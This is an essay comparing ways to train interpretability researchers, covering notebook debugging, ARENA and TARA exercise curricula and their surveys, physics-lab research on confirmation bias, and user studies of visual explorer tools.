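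Learners will be drawn to whichever of these results they hoped to find. Someone who wants feature 6510 to be a clean S detector will welcome the 100% recall from the first-token bug. Someone who has just read about absorption will be pleased to find low recall, which the layer, space and normalisation bugs can all produce. A careless split between training and test words can also favour the second learner's view. If "short" is in one set and "SHORT" in the other, the probe will look better than it is, which makes the case against the SAE look stronger than it is.

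A learner can catch most of these bugs by running three checks before looking at any result of interest. The average number of active features should be near 59 on ordinary text, excluding the first token. In a spelling prompt, feature 1085 should activate on " short" and feature 6510 should not, as Chanin and colleagues found. If the learner shuffles the labels at random, precision should drop to about 17%, the share of S words in the list.

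### Does debugging teach skepticism?

One argument for notebooks is that debugging them teaches skepticism. Suppose recall comes out at 30% and the learner suspects the code. They think of three possible causes and look for a check to distinguish them. They print the number of active features, find 400 instead of 59, and conclude that the word list is probably not to blame. They correct the layer and rerun the code. A researcher who doubts a published claim reasons in much the same way, but may wait months for an answer, while the learner gets one in ten minutes. The learner also sees repeatedly that a tidy plot can be wrong. If Nanda is right that people learn fastest from quick corrections, this should be good practice.

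But much debugging teaches learners only about the library. Until version 6, the SAELens function that loads an SAE returned three objects, and now it returns one. A learner with an old notebook gets a warning, looks up the change and learns something with no use outside SAELens. Larson plans to remove the older TransformerLens loading system in the next major version, so learners will have to make more repairs like this. Fixing the normalisation bug, by contrast, requires understanding that an SAE works only on the kind of activations it was trained on, which is true in any library.

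People also tend to debug results more readily when they dislike them. A learner who expects 90% recall and gets 30% will search for an error, but one who gets 92% will probably start writing up the result. Practice of this kind could teach people to be skeptical only of results that disappoint them.

A learner can also avoid the bugs and the choices by copying a notebook. *Useful starting code for interpretability*, a 2024 list for beginners, recommends making a copy that "you can typically run without any modification" and then changing it. That is a sensible way to start, but a learner who never changes the copy makes no more decisions than someone reading a dashboard. Newer tools take even less work. Lin and colleagues describe InterpKit, a package that steers a model with a single typed command, and AI assistants can write and repair the rest of the code.

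Debugging doesn't help when the code is correct but the measurement is bad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six scores that researchers use to rank SAEs. At some settings, two of the scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The code had no error. Chanin found the problem by asking how a good score should behave and testing whether these scores behaved that way.

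Dvořák's project is a good example of skepticism in a notebook. After reproducing the known result for first letters, he applied two measures of absorption to a new property, whether a word has a capital letter. The first measure tests whether a single other feature supplies most of the concept's direction, and it detected absorption in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for a random direction. The second tests whether the model relies on such a feature, and it detected no absorption in 727 words. Dvořák then tested mundane explanations for the disagreement. Lack of ability was not the reason, because the larger Gemma 2 9B did the task with 91% accuracy and still showed no absorption by the second measure. Nor was the second measure broken at that layer, because it detected absorption for spelling there. He describes the disagreement as small and based on one property.

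All of those checks came after the code worked, and no error message prompted them. One project cannot show that notebooks create the habit of checking working code, because people who already have it may be more likely to do such projects.

No known study has tested whether debugging makes people more skeptical, but a teacher could do so with two versions of a notebook, each with a silent bug. In one version the bug prevents the result students expect, and in the other it produces that result. If debugging teaches skepticism, students who have debugged more should find more bugs of both kinds than students who know the methods equally well but have debugged less. If they find more bugs only when the expected result is missing, they have learned to repair code but not to question results they expect. Until someone runs such a test, as an easy precaution, teachers can require the three checks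 before students see their own numbers, so that students look for errors whether or not they like the answer.

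## What exercise curricula teach and what their surveys measure

Many beginners first use a notebook to do exercises. The author has already run the experiment, removed a few lines of code and written a test for the learner's replacement. The test catches many bugs that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the learner is working towards an answer the author already knows.

### Inside one exercise

ARENA's SAE exercises resemble the investigation of feature 6510, since learners write code that rebuilds parts of a feature dashboard. Its material on induction heads is easier to analyze. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "wrote" followed "Snyder" earlier and "Snyder" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "wrote" and makes the model more likely to repeat it.

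The learner starts with an explanation and a method for finding such heads. They give a small two-layer model 50 random tokens, followed by the same 50 again. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so the model can predict the second copy only by using the first. At each token of the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token 49 places back, which is the one that came next the first time. The learner then completes a function. In simplified form:

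```
def find_induction_heads(cache, seq_len=50):
    """Return the heads that attend strongly, on average,
    to the token (seq_len - 1) places back."""
    # your code here

test_find_induction_heads(find_induction_heads)
```

A typical solution takes about seven lines:

```
    heads = []
    for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
        for head in range(model.cfg.n_heads):
            pattern = cache["pattern", layer][0, head]
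            score = pattern.diagonal(1 - seq_len).mean()
            if score > 0.4:
                heads.append((layer, head))
    return heads
```

Here `pattern` is a table of how much each token attends to each earlier one, and the next line averages the entries 49 places back. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, so 0.4 is a high threshold.

The test compares the learner's list with the correct one. A common mistake is to look 50 places back, which finds heads that attend to the earlier copy of the same token. The test fails immediately, and the learner has to work out why being off by one place matters. Nanda recommends this kind of quick correction, and it is good practice in technical fluency.

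ARENA publishes solutions in a separate notebook that also shows the expected output. Learners can work from a blank file, or skip the exercises and use the solutions as reference code. A finished notebook doesn't show how long a learner worked on an exercise before opening the solution.

On the in-person course, participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work through the notebook in pairs. They can call a teaching assistant through Slack. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form, which ARENA feeds into an algorithm that looks for better pairings. Many participants in the eighth edition called pair programming the most valuable format for this material, but opinions varied more on it than on any other part of the course. A good partner might ask why the cutoff is 0.4, while one who is behind schedule might be happy to move on once the test passes.

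The learner decides how to write the loop, whether to look at attention plots too, and when to give up and read the answer. The exercise sets the model, the random tokens, the length of the repeat, the measurement and the claim. A learner can therefore complete it without noticing that a head that always attends 49 tokens back, whatever the text, would pass the same test. They also don't have to run an ablation to find out whether the model depends on the heads they listed.

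### What participants reported

ARENA surveyed all 26 people who completed its eighth edition in May and June 2026, before the course and on the last day. They rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). ARENA had given much the same survey to the 29 participants of its seventh edition, in January and February. In the table below, a circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour.

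| | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 26 |
| Self-rated skill in interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits, before and after | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Self-study that would equal the one taught week | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Participants whose favourite part was interpretability | 15 | 9 |

(The summary of the eighth edition's results lists 6.4 instead of 6.3.) Participants in that edition were even more confident about building a small one-layer transformer from scratch, a specific task with clear steps, than about the field as a whole. Their average rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves a 10.

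The interpretability week was also the most tightly packed. Several participants found the pace more intense than in other weeks, and some reported that they and others had got only about halfway through the material. This makes the self-rating of 7.9 for identifying circuits harder to interpret, because the first half of the material may be enough to learn the skill, or participants may have rated themselves on the part they had finished.

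The gains were smaller than in January, but the difference may be due to chance. ARENA does not publish how much individual answers varied. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference of 0.7 between the two editions would have a standard error of about 0.5, and chance could easily explain it. On the same assumption, the 2.6-point rise in participants' self-ratings in the eighth edition is far too large to be chance.

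The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) used ARENA's exercises at a much slower pace, covering about one ARENA day per week. It ran on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne, from March to May 2025, for people who could not leave their jobs or studies. Participants spent five weeks on transformers and interpretability, and studied for another three and a half hours between sessions. Of the 21 who started, 19 finished. Participants worked in pairs, which changed every week. The organisers found that differences in skill within a pair sometimes held people back.

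Each week TARA asked participants how confident they were that they could explain the key concepts to a newcomer. They were moderately to very confident, and least confident about a network trained on the board game Othello. This question measures familiarity, while ARENA's question about building a transformer measures fluency. Neither organisation asked about anything close to skepticism or taste.

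### Why the ratings cannot settle much

Neither course had a control group, so nobody knows how far similar people would have got in the same weeks without it. The self-study estimates are a substitute, but they are participants' guesses about something they had not done. One ARENA participant wrote that the main benefit was less the speed than "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". TARA's participants also doubted they would finish the ARENA material alone. They put their chance at 41.8% on average, and 9 of the 19 put it at 30% or lower. Helping people finish may be the most valuable thing these courses do, although it has little to do with whether the exercises build judgement.

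Participants can also change their idea of what a 4 means between the two surveys. ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh edition, about equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, a significant minority too low, and two people too high. For anyone whose first rating was too low, some of the recorded gain is a correction to that rating. The check is useful, but it is also a self-assessment.

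Comparing the weeks gives another reason for caution, because confidence was high in the subject where learners had the most trouble telling good work from bad. The eighth edition's participants felt that the exercises on evaluating language models were less polished than the others and gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to use baselines and statistical significance. Yet participants as a group rated their skill in evaluations at 7.3, the highest of the three main technical subjects, and thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, the shortest estimate for any week. These answers may simply reflect an easier subject.

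ARENA's published results include no test of skills at the end of the course either. The organisers do test applicants, with a coding test and interviews. The eighth edition drew 571 applications, and 27 people started. Of the 26 who finished, twelve had or were pursuing a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. Many of the participants may have learned to doubt a result years earlier, in a physics or epidemiology department.

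This may not matter to an employer, because a graduate who was already skeptical on arrival is still a skeptical hire. It matters a lot to a teacher who wants to use the same exercises but can't select students the same way.

Job outcomes have the same weakness. At the end of the eighth edition, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. ARENA attributes two other hiring processes, still under way at the time, to participants' presence on the course.

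### The trouble with knowing the answer

The stated aim of ARENA's interpretability week is for participants to understand some of the methods and "replicate the results from key interpretability papers". A critic could reply that reproducing a known list of induction heads teaches a learner that induction heads exist, which a good web page could teach in five minutes. The learner can also easily tell when to stop, because the output matches the list.

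Replication teaches people to run the method, and beginners need a correct answer to compare with when their code gives a strange one. It is harder to tell whether working towards known answers leaves people worse at handling unexpected ones. Physics teachers have studied this for years, because students in traditional introductory labs follow instructions to confirm something they heard in a lecture.

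Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Confirming what we know*, read the lab notes of 107 student groups at three institutions. The groups had to test whether the time a pendulum takes to swing depends on how far it swings. They had the textbook formula

*T* = 2π√(*ℓ*/*g*),

in which *ℓ* is the pendulum's length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The size of the swing does not appear in it. But the formula is an approximation for small swings, and careful students can measure where it fails. To compare two measurements *A* and *B*, with uncertainties δ*A* and δ*B*, students calculate

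|*A* − *B*| / √(δ*A*² + δ*B*²).

A value below 1 means the measurements are indistinguishable, a value above 3 means they differ, and anything between is unclear. For a pendulum with a period of 2 seconds, theory predicts that the period is about 0.011 seconds longer for swings of 20 degrees than for swings of 10 degrees. If each measurement has an uncertainty of 0.01 seconds, the value is about 0.8, and the textbook formula, in which the period doesn't depend on the angle, seems to hold. If the students reduce the uncertainty to 0.002 seconds, the value is about 4, and their better measurements contradict the formula.

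The data from 40 of the 107 groups did show a difference. But about 30% of all groups recorded what Stein and colleagues call questionable research practices. Some judged their method poor only because the result disagreed with the formula. Three groups deliberately inflated their uncertainties, which hides any disagreement with the formula. Of the groups with questionable practices, 70% were trying to confirm the formula and another 20% showed mixed signs of doing so. These confirming groups got much the same measurements as groups without questionable practices, but were less likely to reject the formula when their data contradicted it.

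The finding is a correlation, and it covers only what students were willing to write down. The rate also differed significantly between two semesters at the same institution, so Stein and colleagues suspected that it depended more on the teaching than on the students.

Smith, Stein and Holmes followed this up in *How expectations of confirmation influence students' experimentation decisions in introductory labs* (2020), using open-ended surveys, interviews and video of individual groups. Students overwhelmingly arrived believing that labs exist to confirm what they have been taught, which had been the purpose of the great majority of their earlier labs. The questionable practices continued even though the instructors told students the lab had a different purpose. The video also suggested that these practices were more common than the written notes had indicated.

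The earlier labs varied in how closely students had to follow instructions, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the goal of confirming a result does more harm than detailed instructions do. If the same is true of code notebooks, the main problem with ARENA's exercises might be the expected output rather than the explanations, hints and half-written functions.

*Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab* (Descamps, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence on the other side. It analyses one group who expected to confirm a result and failed. The failure surprised them because they had expected a particular result. They took their data seriously, looked for the cause, and came up with their own ideas, measures and apparatus. This is a single episode, chosen because it complicates the usual view, but it resembles the case in the previous section of the learner who expected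 90% recall, got 30% and tracked down the bug.

None of these students were studying neural networks. Most were first-year undergraduates in a graded course, working with real pendulums instead of software. ARENA's participants are adults who competed for a place, and they may be much less inclined to please a teacher. Still, when a notebook prints "test passed", even a confident adult has a strong cue to stop thinking about the exercise.

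### A course that taught comparison

The best evidence that lab exercises can teach skepticism comes from Holmes, Wieman and Bonn's *Teaching critical thinking* (2015). They changed a first-year physics lab course and compared about 130 students who took the new version with about 130 who had taken the old one the year before. Both groups did the same experiments and had scored similarly on tests of physics concepts.

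The instructors told the new group to follow a cycle, and gave marks for doing so. The students compared two sets of data, or data and a model, using a number such as the ratio above, then decided what the number meant and acted on it. A small difference could mean real agreement or an overestimated uncertainty, so they tried to measure more precisely. A large one could mean a mistake in the measurement or a fault in the model, so they looked for mistakes first. The instructors told them that the model might be at fault, but not what to do in that case. These instructions were gradually removed over the course, and by weeks 16 and 17 both groups had the same instructions.

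After the prompts were removed, more than half of the new group still proposed or made improvements to their methods, which Holmes and colleagues put at 12 times the share in the earlier group. The week 17 experiment involved a model too simple to fit good data. More than three-quarters of the new group noticed that the model and data disagreed, nearly four times as many as in the earlier group, and over half explained the disagreement correctly.

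About a third of the students took another lab course the following year, with different instructors and experiments. In that course, 40% of the students from the new group explained why a model failed, compared with 10% of the others, even though everyone had a hint that the model might need changing.

The study was not randomised, and other things may have changed between the two years it compared. The scoring relied on written work, so the earlier group may have had good discussions that they never wrote down. The new group had also practised and earned marks for the kind of behaviour that the study measured. But the behaviour lasted after the marks and instructions stopped, which is what a teacher of skepticism would hope for.

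Improvement took time. In week 2, few students in either group noticed that their data disagreed with the model, and many in the new group wanted better data so that it would agree. With one three-hour lab a week, students had at most about 50 hours of practice by week 17. ARENA's interpretability week has almost as many hours, but they fall within five days and cover many methods. It is unknown whether the same practice works when compressed like that.

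Other physics results support a weaker claim. *Developing skills vs reinforcing concepts in physics labs*, a 2016 analysis of national survey data, found that students in courses focused on skills had more expert-like views of experimental physics than students in courses focused on concepts. The skills courses had fewer labs that verified known results. But instructors classified their own courses, and the courses differed in other ways, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of verification.

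Physics teachers also have a skills test that interpretability courses lack. *Quantifying critical thinking* (2019) describes the Physics Lab Inventory of Critical thinking, which measures how people use data to decide "what to trust and what to do". According to *Assessment of critical thinking in physics labs* (2018), large groups of students showed no statistically significant change on it after instruction. Students whose labs used the comparison cycle scored higher than students in traditional labs, with a medium-sized effect. People with more physics experience also scored higher, but this probably reflects who stays in physics rather than the effect of teaching. Comparing ARENA graduates with beginners would raise the same selection problem.

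### Do the projects answer the objection?

ARENA does go beyond exercises. Participants spend the last week of the course on capstone projects, doing a small piece of research of their own, and the eighth edition added a hackathon. Participants valued having two chances to run a project. TARA set aside 3 of its 14 weeks for projects and required a final presentation. Its participants tried steering, built a test of whether models can judge their own knowledge, and investigated planning in language models. One was turning a project on removing bioweapons knowledge from a model into a research paper.

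These projects let learners make choices that the exercises don't, and fluency from the exercises presumably makes the projects possible. The projects are good evidence that the courses teach more than familiarity, but weaker evidence that participants learn to doubt their results. Neither organisation has published ratings of the projects' quality or counted how many claims held up when checked. TARA reports that 84% of participants were very or extremely satisfied with the support they received, but this doesn't measure the quality of their work.

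Participants also have little time for projects. ARENA's project week doubles as a careers week, and several participants asked for longer projects. Getting one experiment working in a few days is a good result for most people, and they may have to leave out the controls. A longer project after the course could give them time for controls, but changing a few exercises would let them practise questioning their results during the course, while they still have a partner and a teaching assistant beside them.

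### Rewriting the induction exercise

The induction exercise needs only small changes. Learners still write the function and still get an automatic test, so that they know their tool works. But the function now returns a score for every head, without the cutoff of 0.4, and the notebook continues with a new task:

> A classmate ran your function on a one-layer model and concluded that head 3 is an induction head because it had the highest score. Before running anything, write down how likely you think this is and what result would change your mind. Then run at least two comparisons your classmate left out, and decide whether to accept the conclusion.

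The conclusion is false. To find "wrote", an induction head needs the information that "wrote" came after "Snyder". In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can attach that information to "wrote" for a head in the second layer to use, but a one-layer model has no earlier head to do this. The claim is still tempting because some head always ranks first, and the model may predict repeated tokens slightly better than new ones just by favouring any token that has already appeared.

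If head 3 had a high score, two comparisons would show whether it is a real induction head or one that always attends the same distance back.

| Text | Places back | Real induction head | Head that always looks 49 places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random tokens, repeated | 49 | high | high |
| 100 random tokens, no repeat | 49 | low | high |
| 20 random tokens, repeated | 19 | high | low |

The original exercise uses only the first row. If head 3 has a low score in all three rows, the classmate's mistake was to assume that the top-scoring head must be good.

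Half the pairs should get a two-layer model and a true claim. Otherwise learners will soon work out that the right answer is always "reject". Sundstrom and colleagues, whose work Descamps and colleagues summarise, saw something similar in physics teaching. An instructor urged students to try to disprove the model instead of confirming it. Most students changed their behaviour, but they did not necessarily take more control of their own investigation.

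In another version, the exercise's author doesn't know the answer. Learners first run their function on the two-layer model, where they can check their code against the known result. They then choose a larger model that the author has never examined, find the head that scores highest on random tokens, and test whether the model also relies on it to repeat a surname in ordinary prose. They choose the sentences themselves and compare the effect of removing that head with the effect of removing another. Because there is no answer key, the teaching assistant marks the comparison and the reasoning. This takes more staff time, and some mistakes will go unnoticed, so this version suits learners who have already done the classmate version.

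Giving students a false premise does not ensure that they will question it. Phillips, Sundstrom and colleagues (2021), in *Not engaging with problems in the lab*, recorded seven groups of engineering students at Cornell as they tested two models, both wrong, of how a beach ball accelerates as it rises and falls. One model included only gravity and the other added air resistance, but a beach ball is light enough for the upward push of the surrounding air to matter too. Four groups noticed the conflict between their data and the models and worked on it. The other three did not, and treated the lab mainly as a known result to confirm or a set of requirements to get through, even though the whole class had discussed confirmation bias earlier in the same session.

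The rewritten task therefore requires learners to commit to a prediction and run specific comparisons. A notebook that only contained a false claim would probably fail with many of them in the same way. Following Holmes and colleagues, the author could ask for two comparisons in the first few exercises, then one, then none, and see which learners still make comparisons.

Experienced teachers disagree about how much of a lab to specify. *Lessons from pendulums* (Descamps, Tobin and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the pendulum lab by people who share the same theory of learning. Students at Cornell test the formula, students at Tufts test a claim by Galileo, and students at the University of Washington Bothell study whatever affects the period. Cornell and Bothell give instructions for the experiment and the statistics, while Tufts leaves almost everything to the students. The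 differences came partly from what each teacher expected of their students, so ARENA's version of an exercise might not suit the students in TARA's Saturday sessions.

If each rewritten exercise takes an extra hour and some participants already finish only half the week's material, the author has to cut a few replications to make room. A trial could test whether this is worthwhile by giving the new exercises to a random half of the participants and then having everyone sort true findings from planted false ones. One edition of ARENA would be too small, because the trial would need about 63 people in each half, or nearly five editions of 26, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (conventionally half a standard deviation). The free online version of the course could probably supply them sooner.

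## What experiments on learning show about visual tools

As of December 2026, no known study has compared a browser explorer with a notebook as training for interpretability researchers. The nearest evidence comes from beginners learning how language models work. An older and much larger literature covers animations and simulations in computer science and physics classes.

### Beginners with a notebook

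Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) came closest in *PatchLens*, trying both kinds of tool on beginners, though in separate experiments. They first ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students worked through a notebook on the logit lens and then explored a question of their own. Ten finished, and nine of those found something that looked interesting. To see whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, one student gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", probably the start of "copilot".

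The student could not see how to get from this to a conclusion about models in general, and others had similar trouble. They could easily write a single prompt but struggled to design an experiment with many. One student made more variants of a prompt than they could read. Code lets a learner test a hundred prompts, but these beginners did not yet know how to choose prompts that would answer their question.

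After the workshop, some students were more confident that they could explain how a model generates text, and some were less confident. Those who lost confidence had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. That interpretation may be right, but people who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and the workshop had no comparison group.

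Ten students from a later year of the same summer school spent two hours with an early browser version of PatchLens. Lincroft and colleagues asked them mainly about usability, so nobody can tell from the two groups which tool taught more.

### Transformer Explainer against a blog and a video

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest result in favour of a visual tool. The tool is a web page that runs GPT-2 in the learner's browser and draws how data flows from the input text to the predicted next token. Learners can enter their own text, open a component to see its arithmetic, and move a temperature slider that controls how random the output is. A text card guides them through the page in 20 steps.

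Cho and colleagues recruited people online who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it, and randomly assigned them to a popular blog post on GPT-2, a video series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, or the tool. The researchers cut the blog post and videos down to the parts that covered six learning objectives. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions, including one on why a transformer uses several attention heads. The analysis covered 90 people, 30 in each group.

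Tool users got 73.3% of the questions right, or just over five out of seven.

| Measure | Blog readers compared with tool users | Video viewers compared with tool users |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz accuracy | lower (p = 0.021) | lower (p = 0.021) |
| Self-rated understanding | lower (p = 0.006) | about the same |
| Rating of the learning experience | lower (p = 0.026) | lower (p = 0.033) |
| Mental demand | higher (p = 0.044) | about the same |

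Video viewers thought they understood the material about as well as tool users did, but scored about as low as blog readers on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but later admitted forgetting the details by the time of the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand something they cannot recall. If a course had collected only self-ratings, the video would have seemed about as good as the tool.

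The quiz came straight after the study session, with no delayed test, so the advantage might be gone a week later. The p-values also come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the tool. A two-sided test would double the quiz p-value to 0.042, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

There are other reasons for caution. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of their 128 participants for seeming inattentive or dishonest. They judged this partly by asking simple questions about the assigned material, such as the range of the temperature slider. Exclusions like these can bias a comparison if the questions are easier for one group than another. Two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives were also co-authors. One quiz question was about temperature, which only tool users had been able to adjust.

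Even if the result is sound, it favours interaction over passive media and doesn't show how explorers compare with notebooks, because nobody in the study wrote code. A learner with GPT-2 in a notebook can also enter their own text, change the temperature and see the new probabilities at once, so the result may support notebooks as much as explorers. A fourth group with a notebook might have scored higher than the tool users, or might have spent most of the 45 minutes fixing Python errors.

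The study cannot show that interaction alone made the difference either, because the tool also had the guide and a single continuous diagram. Participants rated the guide as the most useful feature. Cho and colleagues had added it because some people who tested an earlier version did not know what to look at first. They point out that scores were relatively low on a component called the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive elements. That fits their view that interaction helped, but the MLP question may have been harder.

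### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared their finished tool, PatchLens, with Transformer Explainer. PatchLens runs models of up to 405 billion parameters on NDIF's computers and displays the logit lens as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. To patch an activation, the learner drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. This is a real intervention, although only at one layer and position at a time.

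Adults with no formal background in AI each used one of the two tools, assigned at random, and the analysis included 61 of them. On a 13-question test, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so Transformer Explainer may have taught more of the tested material, or the two tools may have taught it equally well. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in AI from the start, and one question depended on the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial did not teach.

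The groups behaved very differently, however. Both tools accept any text, but 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Nearly all the prompts from the other 28 just added words to the tool's default sentence. Much of the difference is probably because PatchLens shows nothing until the learner runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that learners try their own after each unit.

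PatchLens users mostly borrowed the form of a question from the tutorial and changed its content. To show that a model knows nothing about earlier conversations, the tutorial offers "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is". One participant asked about a favorite pet instead, and also asked for their mother's name, which they claimed to have told the model yesterday. Another told the model that their favorite color was purple and then asked what it was. If a tutorial demonstrated a controlled comparison, learners might copy that too. Lincroft and colleagues counted the prompts and measured how far they departed from the examples, but did not score whether the prompts tested anything, so the counts do not measure skepticism.

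The self-ratings were again a poor guide to which tool had taught more. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5 against 3.30) but scored lower, although either difference could be due to chance. Within each group, though, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. So a teacher may be able to use ratings to find the weaker students in a class, even if not to judge which of two courses is better.

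Lincroft and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that makes the case for interaction less certain. Interactive web pages improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. On a fourth topic, language models, scores fell in every group, including one that had no tutorial, so the interactive page probably did not cause the fall, but there is no sign that it helped. The page let people hide a word in a sentence, see the model's guesses and watch them change as they edited the other words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learners may need worked examples or other guidance with this subject.

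### Researchers trying out new displays

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) reports a pilot with five doctoral students, the participants most like trainee interpretability researchers. All five worked on interpretability or related topics and already knew about sparse autoencoders. After a tutorial and some practice, each spent 30 minutes using SAEfarer, an interactive set of feature dashboards, to explore a model that sorts news articles into four subjects. SAEfarer opens inside a notebook, but the students worked with ready-made displays, so the pilot did not test learning by writing code.

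Some students doubted the quality of the SAE after finding features that they could not interpret, or whose behaviour was hard to replicate with their own test text. One called SAEfarer a nice tool but thought it would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

A replication can fail for reasons other than a poor SAE. SAEfarer shows only a few tokens on either side of the one where a feature fires most strongly, but the feature may also depend on words elsewhere in the article. Copying the snippet into the test box can therefore give a different result from the one displayed. This is likely to happen with any explorer that shows short extracts, so a learner should paste in the whole passage before deciding that a feature is unreliable. Because the snippets were short, students also could not always tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong when the two disagreed.

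The students gave SAEfarer an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as good. The pilot did not measure learning. It shows that people with research training can be skeptical while using a display, but they may well have been just as skeptical beforehand.

Success at a task can also be a misleading measure. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports that every participant corrected two errors in a model by steering it. One error came from a typographic attack, in which misleading written words, usually in an image, cause a wrong answer. One participant fixed it on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible. That person would get full marks on a test that recorded only the repair. An examiner should therefore ask for the diagnosis before the learner starts steering.

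Many evaluations of visual tools rely on what users think of them. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) asked 31 people to compare their display of a network in training with six established tools. Their display had the highest usability score, and over 70% of participants felt it made training substantially more transparent. That feeling is weak evidence of learning, given how the video viewers did on Cho and colleagues' quiz. Yan and colleagues report no user study for their SAE explorer.

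### What students do with an animation

Computer science teachers have used algorithm visualisations for decades. A typical one shows a list as a row of bars that swap places as a program sorts them by height. *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) analysed 24 experiments on whether such displays help students learn. More than 40% of the experiments found no significant effect. Its main finding was that how students used the display mattered more than what it showed them.

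If this also holds for interpretability, what learners choose to do may matter more than whether they do it in an explorer or a notebook.

In *Evaluating animations as student aids in learning computer algorithms*, Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko report that animations seemed to help students learn a procedure by encouraging them to predict the algorithm's next steps. But students who made predictions from still diagrams improved too, so the benefit may have come from predicting rather than from the animation. A teacher can ask students for a prediction just as easily before they run a notebook cell as before they type a word into a test box.

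Later reviews have not overturned the main finding, but they add less support than their number might suggest. *Exploring the role of visualization and engagement in computer science education* (Naps, Fleischer and colleagues, 2002) argues that even a well-designed display has little educational value unless students do something active with it. Hundhausen co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent confirmation. A later review, *Algorithm Visualization*, notes that almost all teachers approve of the displays and students consistently like them, but that some experiments find no difference in learning while others find real improvement. *Exploring the Role of Visualization Tools in Enhancing Computing Education* (2025), a review of 90 papers, still found a lack of rigorous evaluations.

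Results in mathematics are more favourable. Schoenherr, Strohmaier and Schukajlow (2024) combined 41 studies with more than 10,000 participants and found that visualisations raised learning by about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 69th percentile of the comparison group. The effects were larger in quasi-experiments, which do not assign students at random, so weaker study designs may account for part of the benefit. The result also may not carry over to interpretability, because a diagram of a fraction or a function usually shows something the teacher already understands, while nobody may know what an SAE feature represents.

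### Simulated circuits

Explorers would be a stronger form of training if practice in a browser prepared people to work with the underlying code. The best-known experiment on a similar question comes from physics. In *When learning about the real world is better done virtually*, Finkelstein and colleagues (2005) compared two versions of a lab on electric circuits in a large introductory course. Some students used real bulbs, wires and meters, while others used a computer simulation that also showed electrons moving through the wires. The simulation group did better on questions about the concepts and at building a real circuit and explaining how it worked, even though they had practised only on a screen.

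So practice with real equipment is not always the best preparation for using it. A circuit simulation has no loose connections or flat batteries, and it makes the current visible. Browser explorers have similar advantages. The result also suggests that learners don't need to struggle with faulty equipment to understand what it does.

Students in the simulation built their own circuits, choosing where each wire went and seeing what happened, much as they would at a real bench. Steering a model or typing in test sentences is a reasonable parallel, but reading a dashboard is more like looking at a photograph of a finished circuit. Connecting a real bulb after using the simulation also takes far less new skill than writing a patching experiment in Python after using a browser explorer. The physics result is not evidence that someone could learn Python by dragging cells across a grid.

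The simulation group also had a lab activity to follow. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 1998 review by de Jong and van Joolingen, which found that learners using simulations struggle to form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data, and that they reliably do worse when they explore without guidance. The philosophy students had much the same difficulties in a notebook, so learners seem to need guidance in both formats.

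### How far the results carry over

The grades below are judgements, based on how closely each study's learners, tasks and tests resemble those of someone training for interpretability research.

| Study | Outcome measured | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Familiarity, straight after the lesson | Well to a first lesson on transformers, poorly to research |
| Lincroft and colleagues | Familiarity, plus a record of the prompts people wrote | Moderately to getting beginners to try their own examples, poorly to judging the results |
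| Kerrigan and colleagues | None of the four, only usability and opinions | Poorly, despite having the most relevant participants |
| *From Attribution to Action* | A narrow part of technical fluency | Poorly, except as a warning about how to score a test |
| Hundhausen and colleagues | Mainly familiarity with algorithms | Moderately, because the finding rests on many experiments but in another subject |
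| Finkelstein and colleagues | Familiarity and some technical fluency | Moderately to testing and steering, poorly to reading dashboards |

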